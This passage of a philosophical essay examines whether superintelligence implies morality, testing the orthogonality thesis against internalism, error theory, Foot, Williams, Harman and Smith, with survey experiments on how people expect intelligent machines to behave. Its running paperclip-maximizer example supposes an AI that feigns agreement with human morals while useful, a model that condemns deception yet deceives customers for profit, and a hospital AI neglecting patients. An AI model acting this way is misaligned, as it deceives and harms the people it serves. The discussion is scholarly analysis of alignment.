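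If internalism is a claim about our concept of moral judgement, it may help to ask people how they use the concept. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, cites a survey about two people who smoke marijuana. One says smoking it is wrong, but feels no guilt and doesn't disapprove of others who smoke it. The other says it is not wrong, but feels guilty and disapproves of people who do it. Most respondents thought only the second person really believed smoking marijuana was wrong.

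This is some evidence that people treat feelings as a better guide to moral belief than words. But it does not show that they think a sincere, unmoved judgement is impossible. We often doubt what people say when their feelings and behaviour conflict with it, and a respondent may have thought the first smoker was lying. People's use of a concept could also be confused or vary from case to case.

Prinz, who treats internalism as a psychological thesis, also relies on evidence besides the survey. He argues that moral judgements consist partly of emotions, which motivate, and cites the finding that people judge wrongdoing more harshly when an experimenter has made them feel disgust. The Encyclopedia objects that emotions may only accompany moral judgements. Even if Prinz is right about human psychology, his evidence does not show whether a machine with a different psychology could form moral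 beliefs without emotions.

*Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine experiments, with 3,895 participants in total, on whether people expect more intelligent machines to be more moral. In several, people in Britain read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that a breakthrough in machine learning had taken OmegaAI from very low to superhuman intelligence, or that a pill had done the same for Tom.

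Participants might call a more intelligent machine "more moral" because they expect it to know more about morality. The later experiments therefore defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation. Competence included understanding moral norms and predicting when actions would have bad outcomes. Motivation included wanting to help others, avoid harm and be fair.

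Participants expected both moral motivation and moral competence to rise with intelligence, and competence to rise more. In one experiment with 362 people, the increase in expected moral *motivation* was large for the AI (effect size 1.07) and about half as large for Tom (0.56). In another, with 365 people, participants said directly that greater intelligence would make the AI more motivated to act morally. They also expected it to become more trustworthy, but also more dangerous.

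Many people therefore seem to find something like the conclusion of the argument from moral knowledge natural, even when the experimenters have defined intelligence in roughly Bostrom's way. This does not show that they accept the argument's premises. They may have assumed that engineers who build cleverer machines also make them safer, or applied a rule of thumb that they use for people. As Myers and Everett acknowledge, the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks.

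### Whether these are empirical questions

Some philosophers doubt that experiments could settle what moral judgements are. Clipsham (2012), in *Does Empirical Moral Psychology Rest on a Mistake?*, argues that theories of moral judgement have moral content and so cannot be empirical hypotheses. His main targets are Prinz, Shaun Nichols and Richard Joyce, who use findings from psychology to support such theories. He thinks we must choose between theories of moral judgement in the same way we choose between moral theories.

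The dispute predates the experiments. In 1950 Richard Brandt objected that C. L. Stevenson's emotivism, an early form of expressivism, had unacceptable implications about which considerations are morally relevant. Stevenson replied that he was only trying to understand what goes on in ethics, and that this inquiry was not normative. Clipsham thinks philosophers who claim this neutrality are mistaken. He accepts that empirical evidence may bear on a theory of moral judgement, but holds that whether it does is a moral question.

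The research on psychopaths gives his view some support. When Marshall and colleagues combined the studies of sacrificial dilemmas, they counted a willingness to kill one person to save several as the atypical response. A utilitarian might call the same response correct. Researchers can measure how often psychopaths respond this way without making any moral assumptions, but they need one to say that the response shows a defect in moral understanding. Whether psychopaths have moral knowledge may also affect whether we should blame them for their crimes, so the question is hard to separate from ethics.

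If Clipsham is right, no brain scan or questionnaire could refute judgement internalism by itself. But the argument from moral knowledge would still be vulnerable, because what a machine will do after it has learned to answer moral questions is an empirical matter, even if we need moral assumptions to decide whether its answers express moral judgements.

### Language models

Large language models may seem to offer a more direct test because they answer moral questions fluently. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence, including a 2025 paper by Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, that the answers of more capable current models match human moral intuitions more closely. If capability caused this closer match, that would be evidence against the likelihood form of the orthogonality thesis.

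Myers and Everett attribute this agreement mainly to deliberate training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. They say a capable model without such training, or with its effects removed, does not show the same agreement. To separate the effects of capability and training, researchers would need to compare models that differ in capability but have had the same moral training, or none.

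We should also expect the paperclip system to agree with human intuitions whenever agreement is useful to it. Such agreement is evidence that a model has something like moral competence, but it doesn't establish what the model is trying to do. A more informative experiment would compare what a model calls wrong with what it does when it can act, for instance by running programs or spending money. Asking it "Would you do this?" is not enough, because the answer is text rather than action, and the model may have learned it from how people describe themselves.

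Suppose a model writes that it is wrong to deceive customers and then deceives them because this earns more money. Externalists and expressivists could disagree, as they do about the paperclip system, over whether it really judged deception to be wrong. But the model may not have had any settled view. It may produce condemnations of deception in a conversation about ethics and sales talk in a conversation about sales, much as an actor speaks different lines in different plays. Its text would then not express a judgement, so its conduct would not make it an amoralist.

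If researchers instead found that models' values became more alike as the models became more capable, even without moral training, this would count against the likelihood form of the thesis but not the possibility form. It also would not show that the models were discovering moral truths, since they might have learned the same values from the same human writing.

### Training for almost any reward

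Dung's evidence from reinforcement learning concerns how people train AI systems, not what the systems say. Programs can become very skilful at earning pointless rewards. But unless a system's *final goal* comes from its reward function (the rule its designers use to score what it does), this does not show that skill and final goals are independent.

Whether it does depends on what counts as a goal. Dung uses a modest notion, on which to say that a system has a goal is to describe a pattern in its behaviour. A program that reliably maximizes its score in a video game then has a high score as its goal. On a more demanding notion, a system could learn a goal that differs from its reward. For example, a program rewarded for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level might learn to go right rather than to seek the coin. Designers would then have less control over a system's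 goals than the argument suggests, but the example gives no reason to think those goals are more likely to be moral.

Dung admits several other limits to the argument. A system may fail to learn if rewards are too rare, so not every reward function will work. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a version of inverse reinforcement learning in which the designers do not specify the reward function from outside in the usual way. The argument also may not extend to systems trained only by supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers, since some philosophers think that such systems cannot have goals. This last limit does not apply to commercial language models, because developers add reinforcement learning after the initial training.

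The most important limit of this evidence is that it comes from narrow tasks. Perhaps a machine could learn to negotiate, do science and run a company only if its training rewarded cooperation, and perhaps it would come to value cooperation as a result. That would be a serious problem for the no-extra-difficulty form of the thesis, but it would refute the possibility form only if no other method could produce a mind with the same abilities.

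## Error theory: no facts that move everyone who knows them

Error theorists agree with moral realists that moral judgements are beliefs about objective facts, but they think there are no such facts, so none of these beliefs is true. In *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce (2001) compares moral talk to two other ways of talking that most of us reject. Chemists once agreed that phlogiston was escaping from burning wood, but no such substance exists. Polynesian islanders agreed about which things were *tapu*, a kind of pollution that people could catch from objects and wash off by ritual. A European explorer could learn the word and truly report that the islanders considered something *tapu*, without believing that anything was.

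If error theory is true, the paperclip system may be in the explorer's position, able to use the word "wrong" without believing that anything is wrong. If it did sincerely believe that killing was wrong, it would be making the same mistake as everyone else who believes this.

### Mackie's two steps

Mackie named error theory and gave its best-known defence in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Joyce divides the argument into a conceptual step, about what moral words mean, and a substantive step, about what exists.

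The conceptual step starts from the idea that when we call something good, we say that it meets certain requirements. A good chess move meets the requirements of someone who is trying to win. In ordinary cases, the requirements come from people and their purposes. But Mackie thinks that when we call an act morally good, we refer to requirements that exist without anyone having imposed them. He calls such requirements "objectively prescriptive". The substantive step is the claim that no such requirements exist.

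Mackie uses Plato's Form of the Good to show what facts that move everyone who knows them would be like. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes that knowledge of the Form gives the knower "both a direction and an overriding motive". Anyone who knew the Form would know what to pursue and would pursue it, whatever she happened to want, because the Good has "to-be-pursuedness somehow built into it".

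Suppose some facts moved everyone who knew them, and one of these was that killing people is wrong. If the paperclip system learned this fact, it would have to spare people, however strongly it had wanted to use them for paperclips. This is universal internalism with an overriding motive added, so premises 4 and 5 of the argument from moral knowledge would both be true. Mackie denies that such facts exist. If he is right, the system could learn nothing that would have this effect, which removes this threat to the orthogonality thesis.

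However, false beliefs can also move people. In *The Argument from Queerness*, Lillehammer describes a woman who correctly believes that an act is right and is motivated to do it. If the act were not right but everything seemed the same to her, she would presumably be just as motivated. This suggests that her attitude motivates her, rather than the moral fact. A machine that wrongly believed killing to be objectively wrong might be moved in the same way, even if Mackie is right that there are no objective moral facts. To protect the orthogonality thesis, an error theorist must add that a superintelligence could avoid this false belief, or could hold it without being moved.

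### Which kind of strangeness matters

Mackie's main argument for the substantive step is the argument from queerness, which is that objective values would be too strange to exist. Strangeness alone is not the objection, because Mackie accepts modern physics, and black holes are strange too. His complaint is that values would be strange in a way that nothing else in a scientific picture of the world is. Lillehammer separates several strands:

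- Motivation: objective values would exist independently of our attitudes, yet knowing about them would be enough to motivate us.
- Reasons: they would give people reasons to act regardless of what those people want.
- Supervenience: they would depend on natural facts, such as how much pain an act causes, without following logically from them.
- Knowledge: we would need a special faculty to detect them.

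The first three strands are metaphysical and the fourth is epistemological. Only the strand about motivation bears directly on the orthogonality thesis. The epistemological strand bears on whether a superintelligence could discover moral truths, but it protects the thesis less, since a machine might have a faculty for discovering them that people lack. It also depends on the other strands because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, we need a strange faculty only if we already have grounds to think the values themselves are strange.

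The Encyclopedia also points out that Mackie gives two different examples of objective values. One is Plato's Good, which causes people to act. The other comes from Samuel Clarke, an eighteenth-century philosopher who thought that a situation could have a demand for a certain action built into it. Such a demand doesn't itself cause action, so the paperclip system could recognise it and ignore it. The Encyclopedia finds it arguably more charitable to read Mackie as meaning Clarke's kind of value, and this reading fits his later remark that objective prescriptions would give reasons independent of the agent's desires. If he meant this, his central argument is not about the facts that would threaten the orthogonality thesis.

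Mackie's other argument, from relativity, starts from moral disagreement between cultures. Some practise monogamy and approve of it, and others do neither. He thinks it more likely that their moral views grew out of their ways of life than that one culture has better access to the moral facts about marriage. If he is right, we have less reason to expect minds with very different histories to come to agree about morality as they become more intelligent.

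### Why realists can reject Plato's picture

A realist can reply that moral facts need not have the power Mackie describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a mistake to think that realists must believe in facts that would move everyone. Someone might grasp a moral fact but be temporarily irrational or weak-willed, or have a more permanent psychological makeup that blocks its influence. The paperclip system is an extreme case of such a makeup.

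This reply defends moral realism against one strand of Mackie's argument, and it also protects the orthogonality thesis. If Mackie is right that moral facts would have to move everyone who knows them, and that nothing does, the paperclip system has no moral facts to discover. If the realist is right, the system can discover them and keep making paperclips. The thesis is in danger only if moral facts exist and have the power Plato gave them to move everyone who knows them, a combination that Mackie and nearly all of his realist opponents reject. Christine Korsgaard is a partial exception, because she thinks people and other animals are things in the world that can tell us what to do and make us do it. But the Encyclopedia reports that most philosophers find this idea elusive, and the paperclip system would meet many people without being stopped by them.

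Brink and Joyce both reject judgement internalism, so both allow that someone could judge an act right and be unmoved. They disagree about whether morality is committed to judgement internalism. Brink interprets Mackie as arguing that morality is committed to it, that it is false, and that morality is therefore flawed. Brink agrees that judgement internalism is false, but infers that morality was never committed to it. Joyce replies that this inference begs the question, since an error theorist thinks that people can be committed to falsehoods.

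Mackie may not have been an error theorist in the modern sense. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, counts 46 places where Mackie denies that there are *objective* values, and none where he denies that there are moral values. Mackie also defended a moral theory later in the same book, which Gilbert Harman joked was like proving that God does not exist and then asking whether He is wise and loving. Berker thinks the comparison fails, because Mackie held that moral values exist but depend on our desires and choices. On this reading, "killing people is wrong" could be true even when the paperclip system says it. We would still have no reason to expect the fact to move the system, because the fact would depend on human concerns that the system does not share.

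### Joyce and Olson on reasons

Most error theorists now base their view on claims about reasons rather than motivation. *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* distinguishes two main versions. According to the first, which Joyce defended in 2001, moral judgements presuppose categorical reasons, which apply to people regardless of what they want. According to the second, which Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer defend, moral judgements presuppose irreducibly normative relations.

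Joyce asks which beliefs are "non-negotiable" parts of a concept. For example, we would not translate a foreign word as "phlogiston" if its speakers denied that the substance it named was stored in wood or released by burning. Joyce doubts that the link with motivation is a non-negotiable part of the concept of morality, but thinks that categorical reasons are. If a man says that he enjoys murder and that stopping would not serve any of his desires, we still say that he ought to stop.

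Joyce then argues that there are no categorical reasons. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Myth of Morality*, he holds that a reason must be able to move the person who has it, and that it can do so only if it is suitably grounded in her desires and interests. The reviewer objects that a desire can be a *response* to recognising a reason. For example, I might want to visit a friend in hospital because I see that I have a reason to, rather than having a reason because I want to. If this is right, the paperclip system might in principle acquire a desire to spare people by seeing that it has a reason to. But refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that every superintelligence must respond to reasons in this way.

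Olson rejects the arguments from supervenience, knowledge and motivation. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Error Theory* explains that he finds only a fourth argument convincing. Moral facts entail that some facts *favour* certain actions, as the fact that people would die favours leaving a city alone. This favouring is not just a matter of satisfying a desire, complying with a rule or fulfilling a role. Olson thinks that such irreducible favouring is queer, so moral facts are queer too.

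Olson concedes that his opponents may reasonably see nothing queer in this relation. He thinks error theorists still have the advantage, because they can explain why people have moral beliefs without assuming that any of them are true. The reviewer suspects that the argument then doesn't need the queerness and really depends on preferring the simpler theory.

Even if Joyce and Olson are both wrong, the paperclip system could know that it has such reasons to spare people and still kill them, unless knowing the reasons also motivates. The thesis therefore does not need error theories of this kind. Joyce's case has also changed, and *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality* (Jaquet 2025) describes three arguments from his newer book, based on naturalism, the unreliability of moral intuitions, and moral responsibility. Jaquet finds all three unpersuasive, and none concerns motivational pull.

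### The refined moral problem

Alexander Miller and Seth Whittington argue in *A Note on the Error Theory and the Refined Moral Problem* (2023) that Smith's puzzle has no clear place for error theory, an objection Smith quotes at length. They think he treats error theorists as saying that cognitivism, judgement internalism and the Humean theory really conflict and that none can justifiably be given up, which would make the idea of morality incoherent. But they take Mackie to hold that moral practice is coherent and that nothing in reality corresponds to it. Mackie even thought that some moral judgements were justified, because making them helps people cooperate.

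Smith replies that he and the error theorist can accept all three claims. They agree that moral judgements are beliefs about what everyone would want if fully rational, but disagree about whether there is any such thing. He also denies that the benefits of moral practice show that it is coherent, since talk that commits us to an inconsistency can be useful.

Smith's reading of Mackie comes close to the orthogonality thesis. He takes Mackie to hold that categorical reasons are impossible, not just absent from our world. On this reading, no possible world contains an argument that would convince every rational agent, whatever its existing desires, to acquire the desire to act morally. If so, there could be rational agents that no moral argument would convert. The possibility form of the thesis does not quite follow, because something other than argument might still prevent those agents from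 becoming superintelligent.

Miller and Whittington propose a refined puzzle made up of three claims. The first is that at least one moral judgement expresses a belief about an objective fact, is true and is justified. The second is that anyone who is practically rational and *knows* that an act is right is motivated to do it, other things being equal. The third is the Humean theory. Smith accepts that this version makes it easier to see where error theorists differ from others, because error theorists agree that moral judgements are beliefs but deny that any are true. He objects that the refined puzzle no longer explains why philosophers like Ayer gave up cognitivism. They gave it up because they thought moral *judgement* motivates, and they did not believe in moral knowledge.

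The refined second claim, like premise 4 of the argument from moral knowledge, is about knowledge, so it is closer to that premise than judgement internalism is. But an error theorist can accept it no matter what motivates machines. If there are no moral truths, nobody can know one and be unmoved by it, so the claim is vacuously true.

### Reasons for belief

The companions-in-guilt objection is that arguments like Olson's prove too much. If irreducible reasons for *action* are too strange to exist, then irreducible reasons for *belief* should be too. But it seems absurd to deny that fossils give us a reason to believe that dinosaurs existed. An error theorist who denied it would also have to say there is no reason to believe error theory.

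The orthogonality thesis can hold even if there are no reasons for belief, because intelligence in Bostrom's sense is a kind of skill, which does not depend on such reasons. We can measure a weather forecaster's skill by how often it rains when she forecasts rain, without deciding whether she *ought* to believe her forecasts. The thesis might be in trouble if intelligence were partly a matter of having reasonable beliefs, since without reasons for belief it is unclear what we mean by calling one machine's beliefs more reasonable than another's.

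Olson gives a similar answer on behalf of error theory. He distinguishes evidence, a fact that reliably indicates something, from a normative reason for belief. Smoke indicates fire whether or not anyone ought to believe there is a fire. People who want true beliefs also have an ordinary, desire-based reason to follow the evidence. The paperclip system has a reason of this kind too, because it wants to predict what will happen to its factories.

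There may instead be irreducible reasons for belief, in which case the objection succeeds and Olson's argument fails. Lillehammer points out that these norms might require only that our beliefs and desires be consistent and coherent, without telling us which ends to pursue. A superintelligence would probably have to conform to norms about evidence and consistency, because a machine that ignored them would predict badly. Ignoring a norm against killing need not make its predictions worse, so the two kinds of reason differ in the respect that matters for the orthogonality thesis.

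A more dangerous version of the objection would use Donald Davidson's view, which Lillehammer mentions, that having beliefs and desires at all presupposes being a believer in the true and a lover of the good. If "the good" here means the moral good, the paperclip system could not have the goal of making paperclips, or any other goal. But we could still explain and predict what it did by saying that it aimed at paperclips, and it is hard to see what that explanation would lack. If "the good" only means whatever the agent sees as worth pursuing, paperclips might count as good.

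### A machine that came to accept error theory

The error theorists discussed here write about people, so any account of what a machine would do after accepting their view is an inference. One such machine might be an AI that runs a hospital and, until now, has believed that letting patients die is objectively wrong.

On the Humean theory, the effect of learning that there are no moral facts depends on an agent's final goal. If the goal is to keep patients alive, the discovery gives the agent no reason to stop, because its desire never depended on moral facts. If the goal is to do whatever is right, error theory implies that no action achieves it.

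Such a machine might not be certain that there are no moral facts. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that they exist, and that saving a patient is worth 10 units to it if they do and nothing if they don't. The expected value of saving the patient is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 units, which is still better than doing nothing. But if it also wants paperclips, and could gain 1 unit by neglecting the patient, it will now neglect the patient. When it was certain of the moral facts, it would have saved the patient.

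In *What Would You Do Without Morality?*, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine learning that nothing is right and that "all utilities equaled zero". One commenter asked which of the two to imagine. On the Humean theory these are different discoveries, because an agent can stop believing that anything is morally right and still prefer some outcomes to others.

If the Humean theory is false, moral beliefs may motivate the hospital AI without a separate desire. The AI might then have been caring for patients only because it believed it should. When it gives up that belief, it loses the motivation too, unless the belief has already produced a desire that can survive without it. This would reverse the argument from moral knowledge, with a more intelligent machine behaving worse because it had discovered the truth about morality.

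If error theory is true and every superintelligence would discover it, no superintelligence could have a final goal that depended on believing in moral facts. This is only a small problem for the orthogonality thesis, because a machine could still have a goal such as keeping patients alive without believing in moral facts.

Most human error theorists think people would be best served by preserving morality's role in their lives, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality*. Joyce suggests treating morality as a useful fiction, because thinking "lying is wrong" may help us resist temptations that would harm us in the long run. Olson recommends keeping our moral beliefs in everyday life and being sceptical in the seminar room. Both recommendations depend on what people gain from morality, including self-control and cooperation. The paperclip system could accept the same reasoning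 and keep saying that killing is wrong until it no longer needed people's cooperation.

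## Hypothetical imperatives: morality binds only those who share its ends

Joyce's case for error theory depends on the claim that moral judgements presuppose categorical reasons, which apply to people whatever they want. Philippa Foot had already denied that moral judgements presuppose such reasons in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). She thought morality gives reasons only to people who care about certain things, such as the welfare of others, or who stand to gain by it. Moral judgements can still be true on her view, so the paperclip system may judge correctly that killing people is wrong and yet have no reason to stop.

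### What morality has in common with etiquette

Immanuel Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell people how to get something they want, from categorical imperatives, which apply regardless of what they want. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train because we believe he is going home, we take the advice back when we learn that he is going somewhere else. But we don't take back "you should not steal" when we learn that the thief wants the money and will not be caught.

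Many philosophers conclude that moral judgements are categorical imperatives. Foot replies that rules of etiquette work in the same way. The rule that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to someone who thinks it is nonsense. Similarly, a club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room will not withdraw the instruction on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. Yet hardly anyone thinks that etiquette or club rules, in themselves, give everybody a reason to obey. Anyone who thinks that the moral "should" is different has to explain why.

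Foot finds no good explanation of the claim that we "have to" do what morality requires. In the ordinary sense, a man has to go along if strong men are pulling him, and a nurse has to make her rounds as long as she accepts her job. But moral requirements are supposed to hold without force, penalties or a role that one could give up. Foot suspects that the sense of necessity comes from strict moral teaching, and that we may feel bound when nothing binds us, just as we can feel as if we are falling when we are not. The amoral man "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", because he never accepted the rules he ignores. Nor is he necessarily irrational, since irrational people defeat their own purposes and he may achieve all of his.

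This argument puts the burden of proof on Foot's opponents, but it does not show that they can't meet it. Morality might have some other feature that etiquette lacks and that gives everyone reasons. Foot also made an exception for self-interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she still thought in 1972 that it gives people reasons whatever they desire. An opponent can ask why other people's interests should not do the same.

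### Volunteers

Foot thinks Kant got the psychology wrong when he claimed that people who do not act from duty are ultimately pursuing their own pleasure or happiness. If he were right, a morality of hypothetical imperatives would require us to be truthful only when lying would harm us. But someone can care about the suffering of others and want their good for its own sake. An honest man may want to live openly with his neighbours, which gives him a reason not to lie even when a lie would hurt nobody. Such desires outlast passing moods. Someone who wants to be a respectable philosopher has a reason to get up and work even on mornings when he has no enthusiasm for it.

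Critics object that someone who stops caring still *ought* to care. Foot agrees, in the sense in which the club member ought to keep ladies out of the smoking room, but denies that this gives him a reason to start caring. She points out that during the siege of Leningrad, only the citizens' devotion to their city stood between them and the Germans, and they did not seem troubled that this devotion was contingent. Perhaps moral people should likewise see themselves as "volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice".

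The paperclip system never adopted moral ends. In an earlier version of the paper, Foot imagines someone who asks why he should not steal when he could get away with it. We tell him how much worse off people are when they must constantly guard their possessions, and we assume that he cares how they fare. We could also tell the paperclip system how badly people will fare if it carries out its plans, but it already has this information, which has no bearing on its goals.

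### Having a reason and being moved

Foot's main question is whether the *fact* that an act is right gives everyone a reason to do it, whereas externalism is about whether *judging* an act right necessarily moves the judge. The two views are easy to confuse because both allow someone to agree that an act is wrong and do it anyway without a qualm.

Philosophers have held all four combinations of the possible answers. Smith thinks moral judgements move people who are practically rational, and that moral requirements apply with authority to everyone. Shafer-Landau agrees that morality gives everyone reasons, but thinks someone can make a moral judgement and be unmoved. Gilbert Harman, in *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish edition of a 1975 paper, holds that people who say what someone morally ought to do normally share the attitudes that would motivate doing it. He thinks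 agents without these attitudes may have no reason to act morally. In 1972, Foot denied both that moral judgement must motivate and that moral facts give everyone reasons.

| | Moral facts give every agent a reason | Moral facts give only some agents a reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral judgement necessarily motivates** | Smith (if the judge is practically rational) | Harman (for judgements about what someone ought to do) |
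| **Moral judgement need not motivate** | Shafer-Landau | Foot in 1972 |

Faraci and McPherson use a similar distinction to question what psychopaths can show about moral motivation. Psychopaths seem indifferent to morality, but they may still be moved by their own conclusions about what they ought to do, all things considered. If they make genuine moral judgements, their indifference may be evidence that morality does not settle what everyone ought to do, rather than that people can fail to be moved by their conclusions about what they ought to do. Similarly, the paperclip system could always do what it concludes it ought to do, but never count the wrongness of an act as a reason against it.

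### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1981), goes further than Foot, because his account covers all reasons for action. He starts from an agent's "motivational set", which includes loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as desires. Roughly, someone has an *internal* reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him from the motives he already has to a motive for doing it. An *external* reason would apply to him even if no such deliberation were possible.

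People can be wrong about their internal reasons. A man who wants a gin and tonic has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. Deliberation can do more than find means to ends. For example, someone may imagine an outcome so vividly that he no longer wants it.

Williams takes his example of a supposed external reason from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and none of his existing motives would lead him to join. If the family tradition were nevertheless a reason for him, he would have to be able to act on it. He would first have to come to believe that it was a reason and acquire a new motive, both through correct deliberation and not because his relatives' speeches had swayed him. But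 correct deliberation must start from a motive he already has. If it could take him from there to joining the army, he had an internal reason all along.

Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. He thinks we can sensibly call a man cruel or selfish, but that it is "bluff" to also call him irrational for ignoring an external reason.

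On this account, the paperclip system has a reason to keep people alive only while they run its power stations. Unlike the man with the petrol, it isn't acting on a false belief. But Williams also thinks that imagination can create new desires and that no sharp line separates rational thought from conversion, so a superintelligence that imagined a human death in enough detail might come to care about it. In a person, this might awaken some existing sympathy. Williams's account doesn't exclude the same change in a machine that cares only about paperclips, but it gives us no reason to expect it.

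### Harman's visitors from outer space

Harman imagines that intelligent beings from outer space, who have no concern for human life or happiness, land on Earth. The fact that an action would hurt us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they *ought* not to harm us, or that attacking us would be wrong of them, though we would resist them and regard them as terrible enemies. He says much the same about a contented professional killer who has respected only his criminal "family" since childhood and would laugh if we told him he ought not to kill a bank manager.

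According to Harman, when we say someone morally ought to do something, we imply that he has reasons to do it and that we endorse those reasons. He thinks these reasons must come from the person's goals, desires or intentions. This is why, in his view, it sounds too weak to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews: Hitler could not be motivated by the moral considerations that the remark relies on. The scale of the crime does not explain this, because the same remark sounds less odd about Stalin if we imagine, as an admirer might, that he killed millions in anguish to prevent something worse. Harman still thinks we can call Hitler evil and say that what he did was wrong.

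Foot and Harman would therefore describe the paperclip system differently. On Foot's 1972 view, the moral "should" applies to the system as the club's rule applies to the resigning member, so it ought not to kill people. On Harman's view, we should not say this, but we can say that it is terrible that the system kills them. When the system says "killing people is wrong", Harman could compare it to a spy whose friend has found him out. The spy tells his friend that, as a citizen, the friend ought to turn him in, but that he hopes the friend won't. The spy is referring to attitudes he does not share.

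Some people don't find it odd to say that the visitors ought to leave us alone. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes his students' answers about indifferent Martians whom we cannot harm. Some students agree that it would not be wrong of the Martians to hurt us. Others say that it would be wrong, and that the Martians have a moral reason not to. When Harman reminds them that the Martians are supposed to have no reason at all, some of them give way. Others object, "I thought you meant no reason of self-interest", and cannot see how the Martians could lack a moral reason.

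None of these imagined students doubts that clever, indifferent Martians are possible, which is what matters for the orthogonality thesis. But the example is not independent evidence for the thesis, because Harman stipulates that the Martians are indifferent and assumes without argument that rationality alone does not supply the relevant motives.

### The objection from authority, and Foot's retraction

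Critics object that Foot's 1972 view leaves morality defenceless, because people without the right desires have no reason to act morally or to acquire those desires. Foot replied that the categorical imperative only seems to give us control over people who might stop caring. This does not answer the objection, because someone can have a reason and ignore it. Telling the paperclip system that it has a reason to spare us would not slow down its factories, but the system could still have that reason.

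Foot later changed her mind. In *Rationality and Goodness* (2004), she calls her earlier article "rather notorious" and discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who wrote to his parents in February 1944 that he had been condemned to death for refusing to join the SS. He presumably still wanted to live, and joining would have saved him, so his choice is hard to explain as rational if rationality is based on desire or self-interest. Foot credits the philosopher Warren Quinn with asking why practical rationality should matter so much if it could permit disgraceful actions. She concludes that we should reject any theory on which the boy's refusal cannot be rational.

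In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), Foot also argues from the case of a young smoker who does not care whether he gets lung cancer in twenty years. We think he is being silly, whatever he wants. She says it is very hard to find a basis for practical rationality that includes prudence but leaves out justice and charity. This is a problem for her own 1972 view, which treated self-interest and morality differently.

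Her book *Natural Goodness* (2001) offers a common basis for all of them. We judge living things by what their species needs for its way of life. An owl needs good night vision, so one without it is defective. A blue tit without its patch of blue is merely unusual, because the patch plays no such role in its life. Human beings need justice and charity, so an unjust person has a defective will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a view on which practical rationality is relative to a species.

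Even for humans, this view does not imply that intelligence leads to goodness. When Voorhoeve asks about the "cool calculating man" who never cares about morality, Foot admits that "irrational" may not be quite the right word for him, but says he is defective because he fails to recognise and act on a reason. A man with this defect could still calculate extremely well.

### Whether natural goodness could bind a machine

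According to Voorhoeve, natural goodness is a form of evaluation that "belongs only to living things". If the paperclip system is not alive, it has no natural norms to violate. We could still call it a bad machine if it did not do what its makers wanted, but only in the sense that a toaster can be bad.

Perhaps a machine that repairs and copies itself would count as alive. The Encyclopedia explains that, on Foot's view, even the first or last organism of its kind has a characteristic form of life, so a single machine might have one too. But its norms would then depend on its own needs, which would include metal, electricity, accurate predictions and perhaps honesty between its copies, but might not include living people. Foot tells Voorhoeve that lacking fierceness might benefit a predator in a zoo but could still be a defect. By the same reasoning, a paperclip machine that spared people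 might be a defective member of its kind.

Foot's later view thus gives morality more authority over people, but perhaps less over machines. In 1972, she held that the moral "should" applies even to agents who have no reason to obey it. If moral norms instead come from the human form of life, as she later argued, it is unclear why they would apply to something that does not share it.

### Whether moral ends must be optional

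The orthogonality thesis can be true even if reason requires moral ends. The paperclip system would then be like Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays. He may be irrational, but he can still plan well. If moral ends were rationally optional, the thesis still would not follow, because every superintelligence might come to care about people for some other reason.

Williams concedes that believing we have a reason to do something plausibly gives us some motivation to do it, as long as this leaves room for weakness of will. This is more of a threat to the thesis. If there are external reasons not to kill people, and any superintelligence would discover that they apply to it, then it would have some motivation to spare us, though perhaps not enough to outweigh its desire for paperclips.

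Williams can avoid this conclusion because he denies that there are external reasons. Someone who accepts external reasons can instead deny that believing in them always motivates. On Foot's later view, the paperclip system might discover only that *human beings* have a reason not to kill one another, which would not commit it to any conclusion about its own reasons.

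## Rationalist internalism: what a fully rational agent would want

Williams thought that what people have reason to do depends on the motives they start with. Smith used much of Williams's account of deliberation in his own solution to the puzzle of moral motivation, but he rejected this conclusion. In *The Moral Problem* he argued that fully rational agents would all want the same things, whatever they had wanted before. If this is true of machines as well as people, a fully rational superintelligence would want to do what is right. The paperclip system could then exist only if a superintelligence could be less than fully rational.

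### From judging to wanting

Smith distinguishes motivating reasons, the psychological states that cause an action, from normative reasons, the considerations that justify it. A man who slashes a rival's tyres out of spite has a motivating reason but probably no normative one.

According to Strandberg's account of the rest of the solution, if it is morally right for people to do something, they have a normative reason to do it. What they have normative reason to do is what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. So when Anna judges it right to give money to famine relief, she believes that she would want herself to give if she were fully rational. Smith adds that only some kinds of act count as moral, so a similar belief about going to the dentist would not be a moral judgement.

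A fully rational agent, in Smith's sense, has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, notes that these conditions come from Williams. Smith mainly adds that the agent is not depressed or apathetic, and that she cares whether her desires form a coherent and justified whole.

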